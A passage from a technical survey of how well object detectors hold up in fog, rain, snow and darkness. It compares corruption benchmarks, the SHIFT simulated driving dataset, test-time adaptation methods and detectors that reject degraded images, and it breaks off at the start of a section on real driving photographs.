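Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) built a broader benchmark in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection: Autonomous Driving when Winter is Coming*. They applied 15 kinds of image damage, called corruptions, to test photographs from COCO, Cityscapes and PASCAL VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs. Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Most of the corruptions are noise, blur or digital damage. The weather corruptions are snow, frost, fog and brightness, and rain is not included. The software accepts any image and uses no depth map, so its fog can't thicken with distance as the formula requires.

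The benchmark has two summary measures. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages a detector's score over all corruptions and severities:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c,s)

P(c,s) is the score on images with corruption c at severity s. For PASCAL VOC the score is mAP at an IoU of 0.5, and for the other two it is COCO-style mAP. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

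rPC = mPC / P(clean)

The results below are for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 feature extractor.

| Photographs | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| COCO | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

Cityscapes has many small objects, which may explain why its detector lost the most. On COCO, a stronger feature extractor raised Faster R-CNN's rPC to 57%, while more elaborate designs for the later stages left it near 50%. The best detector in the 2019 study, Hybrid Task Cascade, had an rPC of 65%. These models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

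Only 4 of the 15 corruptions are in the weather group, so neither measure shows how well a detector handles weather in particular. A detector that scores 30 on each of those four and 14 on each of the other eleven has an mPC of 18.3. A detector that scores 15 on each weather corruption and 19.5 on each of the rest has the same mPC, although its weather scores are half as high. Anyone interested in weather has to look at the separate results for each corruption.

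The benchmark also confirms that the size of a change in an image poorly predicts how much it harms detection. Fog and brightness change nearly every pixel but leave local detail intact, and detectors performed better under them than under impulse noise, which changes only a few pixels. This is one more reason to doubt that Fréchet Inception Distance can predict detection failures on MDS-A.

Michaelis and colleagues found a cheap way to make detectors more robust. They made copies of the training photographs in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which destroys the original textures but keeps the shapes, and trained on both versions. On Cityscapes, mPC rose from 12.2 to 17.2 with almost no loss on clean images. The same detectors also did better on Foggy Cityscapes, although no training image contained fog:

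| Training photographs | Clear | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Painted only | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

With ordinary training, simulated fog with a visibility of 150 m cut the detector's mAP by almost half. But its score on the clear photographs is the same as its score on the complete Cityscapes validation set, so the test probably used all 500 of those photographs. Sakaridis and colleagues included only 52 of them in their refined set, so much of this test may show fog over sunlit streets.

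Michaelis and colleagues conclude that scores on their benchmark predict performance in natural bad weather, but their evidence from photographed weather is thin. They trained only on clear-weather frames from BDD100K, a collection of frames from American driving videos, each labeled by weather. Adding the painted copies raised mAP from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain and from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow, far less than the 5-point gain on corrupted Cityscapes images. There was also little to gain in rain, where the ordinary detector scored only 0.2 below its clear-weather result. Many of the "rainy" frames show a wet road and no falling rain.

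### Corrupted views of aircraft

AOT-C applies the same idea to images of aircraft and drones taken from other aircraft. In *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024) added seven corruptions to these images at four severities. Three are weather or light effects (fog, rain and low light), two are sensor faults and two are focus errors. The team tested eight detectors trained on the original images, and the table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5 for four of them. YOLOv5 belongs to YOLO, a family of fast detectors that predict boxes in a single stage, without a separate step to propose regions.

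| Detector | Original | Fog | Rain | Low light | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 49.4 | 32.5 |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 54.0 | 55.2 | 25.2 | 10.8 |
| DETR | 58.7 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 22.5 | 6.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 49.4 | 49.9 | 21.0 | 8.2 |

Rendered fog and rain lowered most of these detectors' scores only slightly, while sensor noise lowered YOLOv5's score by about half and the other three detectors' scores by more than 80%. Arsenos and colleagues conclude that bad weather does not affect detection much. But their benchmark excludes fog thick enough to hide an aircraft, because they argue that corruptions for such small objects must leave the object visible at every severity.

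They also flew two drones with different cameras and collected 10,641 images, some of them in cloud and light rain. YOLOv5's average precision on these images was 37.3, far below its score in rendered fog or rain. It rose to 48.6 after fine-tuning on corrupted images, and the other seven detectors gained between 0.8 and 5.7 points. The gains can't be attributed to the rendered weather alone, because the corruptions also include noise and blur, and the flights differed from the training images in many ways besides weather.

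A detector's average score on AOT-C predicts its rank in the real flights less well than its score on clean images does. It should predict the rank better if corrupted images measure something that clean images miss. Across the eight detectors, the rank correlation with the flight results (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) is 0.43 for the reported AOT-C averages and 0.71 for the clean scores. Eight detectors are too few to conclude much from the difference, but the result doesn't support choosing a detector by its score on corrupted images.

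### Fog and rain on KITTI

KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images, contains only good weather. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) used KITTI's depth maps to add rendered fog and rain to the images. YOLOv3, trained on the clear images, had an mAP of 77.5 in clear weather, 69.0 in rendered rain and 34.2 in rendered fog. In fog, average precision for pedestrians fell by two thirds, from 67.3 to 23.1, while for cars it fell by about half.

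Mirza and colleagues also tested YOLOv3 on real rain in NuScenes, another driving dataset. Its mAP was 66.8 by day and 60.2 in rain. This 10% relative loss is close to the 11% loss in KITTI's rendered rain, but the similarity means little because the NuScenes detector was trained on about 4,400 rainy images and the KITTI detector on none. None of their datasets contains real fog, so the largest drop in the study, which came from simulated fog, can't be compared with a result on real fog.

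### Newer detectors in rendered and photographed weather

These benchmarks use a few fixed severity levels, which makes it hard to tell how strong an effect must be before a detector begins to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, instead raised the strength of each effect from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. They used a library of image filters to add fog, rain, snow or one of four lighting effects to 100 photographs, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO. For each photograph, they recorded the lowest strength at which the detector's best detection changed class or moved too far. The average first failure coefficient (AFFC) is the mean of these values across the photographs, and higher is better.

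Faster R-CNN had an AFFC of 71.9% over the seven effects. YOLOv5s reached 43.0% and the much newer YOLOv11s 43.5%. A model from the Detectron2 software library scored lowest, at 39.6%. In fog, the coefficient was 70% for Faster R-CNN, 59% for YOLOv5s and 61% for YOLOv11s. In snow, YOLOv5s failed at only 19% and YOLOv11s at only 15%.

All four models' confidence dropped sharply between 0 and 2.5% snow, then climbed back as the snow grew heavier. This probably reflects the filter more than the detectors, since the filter evidently makes an abrupt change at its lowest setting. Rain caused similar jumps at about 40% and 60%, and only fog lowered confidence smoothly.

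AFFC also can't be converted into a loss of mAP or recall. It compares a detector's output with its own output on the clear photograph, not with ground truth, so a detector that is consistently wrong counts as robust. It also follows only one detection per image, so a detector could lose every pedestrian in the scene and still pass if it kept the nearest car. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above 70% fog. But 70% is an average, with the output on some photographs changing well before that, and the percentage has no known equivalent in metres of visibility.

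Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, used photographs of real weather instead. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a collection of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. ACDC has no severity levels. The table shows how much of its clear-weather mAP (at an IoU of 0.5) each detector lost.

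| Detector | Clear mAP | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Fog had almost no effect on mAP, in sharp contrast to Foggy Cityscapes. YOLO11m found 76% of cars in both clear weather and fog, but its recall for people fell from 55% in clear weather to 45% in fog and 36% at night. The loss in fog didn't show in mAP, which averages over classes, because bus detection improved. That improvement was measured on only 23 buses. Buses also account for much of the drop in mAP in rain, where YOLO11m lost 52% of its average precision for buses and only 6% for cars.

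Mahin and colleagues attribute the drops solely to the change of environment. However, the test images come from a different dataset, ACDC, with other streets and cameras. The study has no clear-weather test on ACDC to separate the effects of these differences from those of the weather. ACDC's fog may be thin, or its foggy streets may be easier than BDD100K's clear ones. The comparison of designs is also uncertain for DETR. Its clear-weather score is less than half that of most other detectors, which suggests that the shared training settings suited it badly.

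### Compared with a simulated scene

Rendering weather on a photograph produces a pair of images that differ only in the weather. If a detector finds a van in the clear photograph and misses it in the foggy copy, the rendered fog must have caused the miss. Photographs of real bad weather, such as those in the test set COCO-O, have no matching clear version. A simulator can also produce exact pairs, although the MDS-A sets don't provide them because they show different views of their city. But a simulator can't match the detail of a real scene, such as worn paint, cluttered pavements and people more varied than a small stock of digital models.

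Weather effects added to a photograph are less physically consistent than those rendered in a simulator. AirSim can place a falling leaf in front of one car and behind another, and it has an exact distance for every surface. A photograph keeps its original lighting and shadows, and an error in its depth map gives part of a car the wrong amount of fog. The people and traffic in the photograph also behave as they did on a clear day.

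As in MDS-A, the ground truth may include objects that the weather hides completely. At β = 0.06, t is 0.0025 for a car 100 m away, which reduces even the difference between pure black and pure white from 255 steps in an ordinary image file to less than one. But the depth map gives the distance of every object, so an evaluator could leave out objects below a chosen t, or report recall separately for each distance.

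Fully simulated scenes have worked well for training. Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, made 25,000 computer-generated street scenes with fog. Their models did better than earlier approaches on real fog around Zurich, and better still when the training also included data used in earlier work. The task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, so the result may not carry over to detectors. Images that are useful for training are also not necessarily good for testing, since a detector may learn to ignore low contrast even from unrealistic fog.

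Fog would be easier to render in drone images than in car images. If a camera points straight down from 50 m, the ground at the center of the image is 50 m away, and ground 30 degrees off-center is 58 m away. With β = 0.02, t falls only from 0.37 to 0.32 over that range, so the drone's altitude can largely replace a depth map. Researchers could add this fog to real aerial photographs and check whether detectors trained with and without weather effects differ as much on them as on MDS-A.

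## SHIFT: gradually changing weather in a driving simulator

Fog can thicken over a few minutes on a real drive, but MDS-A and the photograph benchmarks test detectors on separate sets of images, each with a fixed kind of weather. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of simulated driving videos, some of which start in clear daylight and change gradually to fog, rain or darkness. With these videos, researchers can measure how performance falls as conditions get worse, and test models that adjust themselves during the drive.

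### Building the dataset

The videos come from CARLA, the driving simulator that Pathiraja and colleagues also used for their fog tests. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, like AirSim, and fills its streets with simulated traffic. In SHIFT, a car drives through eight locations with five cameras facing different directions, a second front camera for stereo vision, a depth camera, a 128-channel laser scanner, and sensors for position and motion. All of them record ten times per second. The dataset has 4,850 sequences, totaling more than 70 hours of driving and 2.5 million frames. Every frame is labeled, and the labels support 13 tasks, including object detection, semantic segmentation, tracking and depth estimation. The detection labels cover cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians.

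Sun and colleagues varied the clouds, rain, fog, time of day, and number of vehicles and pedestrians. These conditions stay fixed within each of the 4,250 "discrete" 50-second sequences. Every combination is equally common, so foggy streets are as busy on average as clear ones.

In the other 600 sequences, one condition changes continuously. Either the weather goes from clear to overcast, rain or fog, or the time goes from day to night. The condition reaches its extreme halfway through the sequence and then returns to its starting state. The same change happens at three speeds, in 500 sequences of 20 seconds, 80 of 200 seconds and 20 of about 33 minutes.

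CARLA's weather settings run from 0 to 100 and, like AirSim's, have no physical unit. In SHIFT, rain comes with clouds, water on the road and a little fog, and fog comes with clouds. This is more realistic than rain from a clear sky onto a dry road, but it makes the effect of the rain itself harder to isolate.

### Detection scores in fixed conditions

Sun and colleagues trained three detectors on clear daytime images only: Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, and Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages. They plot the results for all three but give exact scores only for Faster R-CNN. They ran the weather tests in daytime and the dusk and night tests in clear weather.

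| Test condition | mAP | Change from clear daytime |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daytime | 46.9 | |
| Partly cloudy | 47.4 | +1% |
| Overcast | 41.1 | −12% |
| Rain | 41.3 | −12% |
| Dawn or dusk | 37.3 | −20% |
| Fog | 21.0 | −55% |
| Night | 15.4 | −67% |

Rain lowered mAP no more than an overcast sky did. Since all of SHIFT's rain settings include at least 70% cloud, much of the drop in rain may come from the duller light. In foggy scenes, the fog itself probably caused most of the drop, because the fog settings include 60 or 80% cloud and partly cloudy skies did not lower mAP.

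Most of the errors in rain and fog were missed objects. The weather lowered the detectors' confidence, which put many correct boxes below the threshold. Error detection rules only discard boxes, so they could not have recovered these objects.

These scores are mainly of historical interest because all three detectors were already several years old in 2022. The fog score also combines two very different fog densities, 30 and 90 on CARLA's scale, so a detector that works in thin fog and fails completely in thick fog could have the same mAP as one that does moderately badly in both.

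### Performance against intensity

An evaluator can use the continuous sequences to separate such cases by grouping the frames by fog density, computing mAP for each group and plotting the results as a curve. The point of failure is the lowest density at which mAP falls below what the task requires.

Scores from two separate test sets don't show where that point is. Suppose a task needs an mAP of 30, and a detector scores 46.9 in clear weather and 21.0 in dense fog. A straight line between the two scores crosses 30 about 65% of the way to dense fog. But the detector's score might fall below 30 at 20% of the way, or it might stay above 30 until 90% and then drop sharply.

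A reliable curve requires many sequences, because the car keeps moving while the fog thickens. If the car leaves a busy street for an empty road halfway through, the curve reflects the change in traffic as well as the fog. Pathiraja and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the same scene at five fog settings, but this gives a much coarser curve.

Sun and colleagues published curves of performance against weather intensity only for semantic segmentation. For detection, *CD-Buffer* (2026) gives three points, using fog rendered onto KITTI photographs. With a detector trained on clear images, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 50.5 at a fog distance of 150 m to 30.8 at 75 m and 21.3 at 50 m. If these distances are visibilities, the attenuation coefficient β rises in equal steps, from 0.02 to 0.04 to 0.06 per metre, but mAP falls by almost 20 points over the first step and only about 10 over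 the second. A test in the thickest fog alone would show a large loss, but not that most of it had already occurred at 75 m.

### Comparison with real driving data

To check whether the simulated drops resemble real ones, Sun and colleagues also trained and tested the three detectors on the real driving videos of BDD100K. They conclude that the detectors' ranking and relative drops follow a similar pattern in both datasets. For detection, they support this with a pair of plots but give no numerical measure of agreement.

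Exact scores are available for one segmentation model, DRN-D. At night it lost 49% of its clear-weather score on SHIFT and 57% on BDD100K. In rain it lost 35% on SHIFT and 22% on BDD100K. SHIFT therefore correctly shows that night is harder than rain for this model. The larger loss in SHIFT's rain may mean that the simulated rain is too harsh, or that the real rain is too mild, since many of BDD100K's "rainy" frames show only a wet road.

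The agreement is worse for confidence. Sun and colleagues measured segmentation models' expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They compared a single model with an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models.

| Calibration error (%) | Clear daytime | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, single model | 3.3 | 48.8 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
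| SHIFT, ensemble | 1.4 | 23.4 | 8.9 | 36.9 |
| BDD100K, single model | 9.6 | 9.7 | 7.7 | 48.6 |
| BDD100K, ensemble | 12.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 39.8 |

Sun and colleagues take these results as further evidence that conclusions from SHIFT transfer to the real world. That is reasonable for night but not for fog or rain. On SHIFT, both kinds of weather made the single model badly overconfident or underconfident, and the ensemble removed much of the error. On BDD100K, neither harmed calibration, and the ensemble was slightly worse than the single model. An engineer who relied on SHIFT would run several models to correct a calibration problem that doesn't appear on the real images.

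Simulated frames were of limited use as extra training data for Faster R-CNN. Trained only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, the detector had an average precision of 26.5 in that dataset's other conditions. Adding 5,000 SHIFT frames from all conditions raised this to 27.4, but adding 10,000 instead lowered it to 25.4.

### Models that adapt while running

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it is in use, with only the unlabeled images it encounters. An error detector assesses the model's output without changing the model. Adaptation can therefore recover objects that the original model would have missed, but it can also damage a model that was working well. One common approach, called mean teacher, runs two copies of the model. The "student" learns from the boxes that the "teacher" predicts, and the teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's. *Exploring Test-Time Adaptation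 for Object Detection in Continually Changing Environments* (2024) points out that errors accumulate if the teacher's boxes are poor. Other methods adjust the model until its internal features have roughly the same statistics as on the training images.

Sun and colleagues tested TENT, which updates a model to make its predictions more confident, on segmentation. TENT improved performance in the new conditions, but the model did not recover its original performance when the video returned to clear daytime, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The learning rate that worked best at night also caused the largest drop in daytime performance, and slow changes required a lower rate than fast ones. An operator has no labels for choosing the rate and doesn't know how fast the weather will change. Sensitivity to the learning rate may explain why TENT often did worse on SHIFT than a model with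 no adaptation in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025).

*What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns SHIFT into two tests of how well object detectors adapt. SHIFT-Discrete has about 15,300 images in a fixed order: cloudy, overcast, foggy, rainy, dawn, night and finally clear. The last stage shows whether the detector has lost accuracy in clear weather after adapting to the other conditions. SHIFT-Continuous has four sequences of 4,000 frames that change from clear weather to fog or rain and back.

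Their own method, SKIP, adds small modules to the detector and changes only those modules, which have less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. *Continual Adaptation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also adds small modules, but uses a second network to generate their parameters to suit the current scene. NORM and DUA adjust only the statistics the network uses to rescale its features, while ActMAD and mean teacher change the whole model. The table gives mAP for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 feature extractor.

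| Method | Fog | Clear, at the end | Mean of all seven conditions | Clear to fog and back | Clear to rain and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 19.7 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| NORM | 22.9 | 45.5 | 37.7 | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| DUA | 27.7 | 21.1 | 27.3 | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| ActMAD | 18.0 | 44.3 | 34.1 | 12.7 | 16.3 |
| Mean teacher | 26.8 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| SKIP | 26.9 | 45.0 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
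| Generated modules | 27.6 | 45.3 | 39.5 | 21.2 | 23.1 |

DUA's results show why the length of a test matters. It has the best score in fog and on the sequences from clear to fog and back, but by the end of SHIFT-Discrete its clear-weather mAP has fallen by more than half. With this feature extractor, DUA also has a slightly higher average on SHIFT-Continuous than Li and colleagues' method (22.5 against 22.2), although they claim the highest average for theirs. Their method is much safer over a long drive because it keeps nearly all of its clear-weather performance.

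The best adapted detector scores only about 28 in fog, compared with 45.6 in clear weather. A better feature extractor helps almost as much as adaptation. With Swin-T, a small transformer, Faster R-CNN averages 38.5 over the seven conditions without adaptation, and the generated modules raise that to 41.0.

Without adaptation, the detector does worse on the sequences that go from clear to fog and back than on the fog images alone, even though the sequences include clear frames. Darkness or difficult traffic in those few sequences may be responsible, so the continuous scores don't isolate the effect of fog. Yoo and colleagues also report a lower mAP at dawn (20.1) than at night (35.3), whereas Sun and colleagues found dawn much easier. The dawn and night columns may have been swapped, which would leave the averages unchanged.

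SKIP also has to decide when to adapt, and its signal for this needs no labels. It keeps a running mean of the detector's features and compares it with the mean from training:

gap = ½ (μ_test − μ_train)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_test − μ_train)

Here μ_test and μ_train are the two means, and Σ is the covariance of the training features, so a difference counts more in a feature that normally varies little. SKIP updates the modules if the gap is more than 1.1 times the gap between two samples of training images, or more than 1.05 times its own recent average. On SHIFT-Discrete, SKIP raised the speed from 12.9 images per second with constant updating to 21.5, with no loss of mAP. The unadapted detector processed 30.1 images per second.

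An operator could use the same signal as a warning that conditions have changed, but it doesn't show which boxes are wrong. It also becomes less informative once adaptation begins, because the updates are designed to shrink the gap. A small gap could mean that the detector has recovered, or only that its average features are close to their earlier values again.

*TTA-DAME* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a 2023 challenge on adapting object detectors to SHIFT's changing conditions. A classifier labels each frame as day or night with 94.5% accuracy. Night frames go to a detector trained on darkened images. For day frames, the system merges the boxes from a DINO detector that adapts, another that stays fixed, and a YOLOv8 model.

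DINO with mean teacher alone had an average precision of 47.1 on the validation videos, and the full system reached 49.4. The classifier and the night detector added only 0.4 points. Merging the three detectors added 0.6 points and raised average recall from 59.3 to 62.2, which fits the finding on MDS-A that several detectors together find more objects than one. Jeon and colleagues don't report DINO's score without adaptation, so we can't tell from their results how much the adaptation helped.

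More recent work suggests that adaptation may help stronger detectors less. *FogTTA* (2026) adapted RF-DETR, a fast transformer detector, to Foggy Cityscapes and raised its mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 56.1 to 57.6. In SHIFT's fog, the older Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 gained about 8 points from adaptation. But the two benchmarks differ in their images and scoring, so only testing RF-DETR on SHIFT could show how much of the difference is due to the detector.

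## Detectors that reject whole images they cannot handle

Even the best adapted detector did badly in SHIFT's fog, and it still returned boxes for every frame. Some systems can instead reject a whole image, which warns a driver or operator not to rely on the detector at that moment. The warning covers missed objects as well as wrong boxes, but rejecting the image also discards its correct boxes.

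### Self-aware object detection

Oksuz and colleagues call their version of this task self-aware object detection. For each image, the system returns the usual list of boxes and a decision â, which is 1 if the system accepts the image and 0 if it rejects it.

They make the decision for the whole image because they consider out-of-distribution detection ill-defined for single boxes. Earlier tests counted every box on an image without objects of the trained classes as out-of-distribution, and every box on any other image as in-distribution. But training photographs contain many unlabeled objects. If flags often appear in the background of those photographs, a flag that the detector later puts a box around belongs to no trained class, yet it isn't new to the detector either. The earlier tests would count that box as in-distribution if the image also shows an object of a trained class, such as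 a car, and as out-of-distribution otherwise. Settling such cases would require labeling every pixel of the training set. It is simpler to define a whole image as out-of-distribution if it contains no object of the trained classes.

### From box scores to an image score

If a box has a confidence of p, its uncertainty is 1 − p. Oksuz and colleagues tried several ways of combining these values into one uncertainty for the image. To compare them they used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results for Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs:

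| Image uncertainty | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| Sum over all boxes | 20.9 |
| Mean over all boxes | 84.1 |
| Mean of the five most certain boxes | 93.4 |
| Mean of the three most certain boxes | 94.1 |
| Mean of the two most certain boxes | 94.4 |
| The most certain box alone | 93.8 |

The sum does worse than guessing, probably because Faster R-CNN returns more boxes on photographs full of familiar objects, and every box adds to the sum. The mean over all boxes includes dozens of low-scoring ones. The mean over the three highest-scoring boxes worked well for all the detectors in the study, so it became the standard choice. If those boxes score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the image's uncertainty is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15)/3 = 0.10.

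The AUROC of 94.1% is high partly because many of the test images are easy. About 42% of the unfamiliar images are close-ups of house numbers, for which the AUROC is 99.8%. The AUROC is 83.7% for photographs of everyday scenes that contain no familiar object.

Uncertainty based on the three highest-scoring boxes can also be misleading in bad weather. If three nearby cars each score 0.95, the image's uncertainty is 0.05, however many pedestrians the fog hides behind them. An empty road on a clear day has no high-scoring boxes, so it can get the same uncertainty as a foggy road on which the detector has missed everything. The test does not expose this problem with empty roads because every image that the system should accept contains at least one familiar object.

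To set the acceptance threshold, an engineer needs examples of images to reject, but an ordinary validation set has none. Oksuz and colleagues made some by blacking out every labeled object in the validation images. They then chose the threshold that best separated the originals from the blacked-out copies, as measured by balanced accuracy, the harmonic mean of the share of familiar images accepted and the share of unfamiliar images rejected. With this threshold, Faster R-CNN accepted 94.7% of the familiar test images and rejected 81.6% of the unfamiliar ones, for a balanced accuracy of 87.7%. A simpler method, setting the threshold to accept 95% of the validation images, gave 83.2%. Neither method uses images of bad weather to set the threshold.

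### When a detector may refuse

The test has two versions, one for everyday photographs and one for driving. In both, the test images come from a different collection than the training images. The system should accept images that contain familiar objects and reject images that don't. Each corrupted image has one of 15 corruptions, similar to those in Michaelis and colleagues' benchmark, at severity 1, 3 or 5. If the system rejects an image at severity 1 or 3, every object in it counts as missed. At severity 5, the highest level, it may reject the image without penalty, but if it accepts the image, its boxes count toward the score.

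This rule depends on the corruption setting, not on how well the detector performs. Faster R-CNN's mAP on the everyday photographs was 27.0 without corruption, 20.3 at severity 1, 12.8 at severity 3 and 6.9 at severity 5. The rule doesn't let it reject images at severity 3, although it has already lost more than half its mAP there. The same cut-off applies to every corruption, although Michaelis and colleagues found that detectors perform much better in fog than with impulse noise. For a car, a more useful rule would forbid rejection whenever the detector can still find, say, 90% of the pedestrians within braking distance.

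### Detection Awareness Quality

Oksuz and colleagues combine the results into one number, Detection Awareness Quality (DAQ). It builds on an error measure called localisation-recall-precision (LRP):

LRP = (FP + FN + Σ(1 − q)) / (TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, wrong detections and missed objects. The sum runs over the correct detections, and q measures how well each box fits, from 0 for a box that barely counts as correct to 1 for a perfect fit. The earlier street example had 6 correct detections, 2 wrong ones and 4 missed objects. If the correct boxes have an average q of 0.8, LRP is (2 + 4 + 1.2)/12 = 0.60.

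In-distribution quality (IDQ) is the harmonic mean of 1 − LRP and 1 minus the calibration error, the gap between confidence scores and actual performance. IDQ_T is the same measure on the corrupted images. With BA for balanced accuracy,

DAQ = 3 / (1/BA + 1/IDQ + 1/IDQ_T)

Deformable DETR, a later version of DETR, had an LRP of 0.723 and a calibration error of 0.164 on the uncorrupted images. Its IDQ is the harmonic mean of one minus each of these errors (0.277 and 0.836), which is about 0.42. Its BA was 0.889 and its IDQ_T was 0.296, and the harmonic mean of all three scores gives a DAQ of 0.435. An ordinary average would be 0.534, higher than the DAQ because the harmonic mean gives more weight to the weakest result.

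| Images | Detector | BA | IDQ | IDQ_T | DAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Faster R-CNN | 87.7 | 38.5 | 26.2 | 39.7 |
| Everyday | RS R-CNN | 88.9 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 41.2 |
| Everyday | ATSS | 87.8 | 39.7 | 27.8 | 41.4 |
| Everyday | Deformable DETR | 88.9 | 41.7 | 29.6 | 43.5 |
| Driving | Faster R-CNN | 91.0 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 43.0 |
| Driving | ATSS | 85.8 | 43.5 | 30.8 | 44.7 |

These detectors are old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. All were much better at rejecting unfamiliar images than at detecting objects in corrupted ones. On the driving images, ATSS had the higher DAQ even though it was worse at deciding which images to accept.

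DAQ is a weak measure of whether a detector refuses the right images in bad weather. BA covers only unfamiliar content. At severity 5 the detector can raise its IDQ_T by refusing images on which it would do badly, but it is not directly penalized for refusing images it would have handled. In a separate, more informative analysis, Oksuz and colleagues grouped the familiar images, with and without corruption, by the detector's uncertainty and computed mAP for each group. They found that mAP fell as uncertainty rose, so refusing the most uncertain images would exclude those on which the detector does worst on average.

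### Learning what a degraded image looks like

A score computed from boxes provides little information when a detector returns few boxes or none. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) instead judge the image from the detector's internal features. They add a small network to a trained detector. The network learns to produce similar embeddings for images with the same kind of damage, whatever the images show. They call the resulting arrangement of embeddings the "degradation manifold".

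1. The network takes features from several depths of the detector, six in the case of YOLOv10-m. Noise is easiest to recognize in the early layers, while severe damage also affects the later ones.
2. It condenses them into one embedding z, scaled to a length of 1.
3. For training, software picks a random sequence of damaging operations, such as blur followed by compression, and applies it to two different photographs.
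4. Training pulls the embeddings of these two images together and pushes them away from the embeddings of images with other kinds of damage.
5. The software also enlarges the central part of each damaged image to full size, which makes it less sharp. Training pushes these versions away from the originals, so the network has to notice small losses of detail.

For a matching pair a and b, the training loss is

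loss = −log( exp(cos(a,b)/T) / Σₖ exp(cos(a,k)/T) )

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, k runs over all the other embeddings in the batch, and T is a constant called the temperature. The loss is small when b is much more similar to a than the others are.

To measure how far an image is from clear conditions, Becker and colleagues average the embeddings of undamaged training photographs into a prototype μ. The degradation score is

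S = 1 − cos(z, μ)

An embedding that points in the same direction as the prototype scores 0, and one at 60 degrees scores 0.5. The system rejects images that score above a threshold, which an engineer sets using clean images to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. A new camera may require a new threshold. In the main version the detector does not change, so its boxes stay the same. The extra network adds 0.67 milliseconds to the 4.87 milliseconds that YOLOv10-m takes per image.

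### Results on corrupted photographs

Becker and colleagues tested how well the score separates clean COCO photographs from copies with mixed corruptions. The test corruptions differed from the training operations, though both include blur, noise and compression. The table gives AUROC for the new method and some of the alternatives.

| Method | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
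| Degradation manifold on YOLOv10-m | 88.6 | 89.8 | 97.1 |
| Classifier trained to separate clean from damaged images | 85.4 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| Activation histograms | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |
| ARNIQA embeddings | 73.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 |
| BRISQUE | 74.7 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| Confidence of the three best boxes, RetinaNet | 52.9 | 61.5 | 77.7 |
| Normalizing flow, early layers | 49.7 | 55.1 | 73.6 |

Activation histograms compare the detector's internal values on an image with those on its training images. ARNIQA and BRISQUE measure image quality. A normalizing flow estimates how probable an image's features would be if the image were clean. RetinaNet is another single-stage detector.

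With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images, the manifold flags 74% of the damaged images at severity 1, 79% at severity 3 and 91% at severity 5. Box confidence flags 10%, 21% and 47%.

Much of the manifold's lead seems to come from training on damaged images. The classifier in the second row is trained on the same detector features and the same kind of images, with a simpler objective, and is only 3 to 7 points behind.

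Box confidence does much worse here than in the study by Oksuz and colleagues, where a similar score reached about 94%. They used the score to recognize unfamiliar content, whereas here it has to recognize damage to familiar scenes. Its AUROC of 53% at severity 1 may not be a fault, because if slight damage doesn't harm detection, a score that reflects the detector's performance shouldn't change much. The test gives a monitor credit for flagging any damaged image, including those the detector handles well.

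### Sorting real photographs by weather

Becker and colleagues also tested the method on three collections of real driving images. They compared clear weather with bad weather in each:

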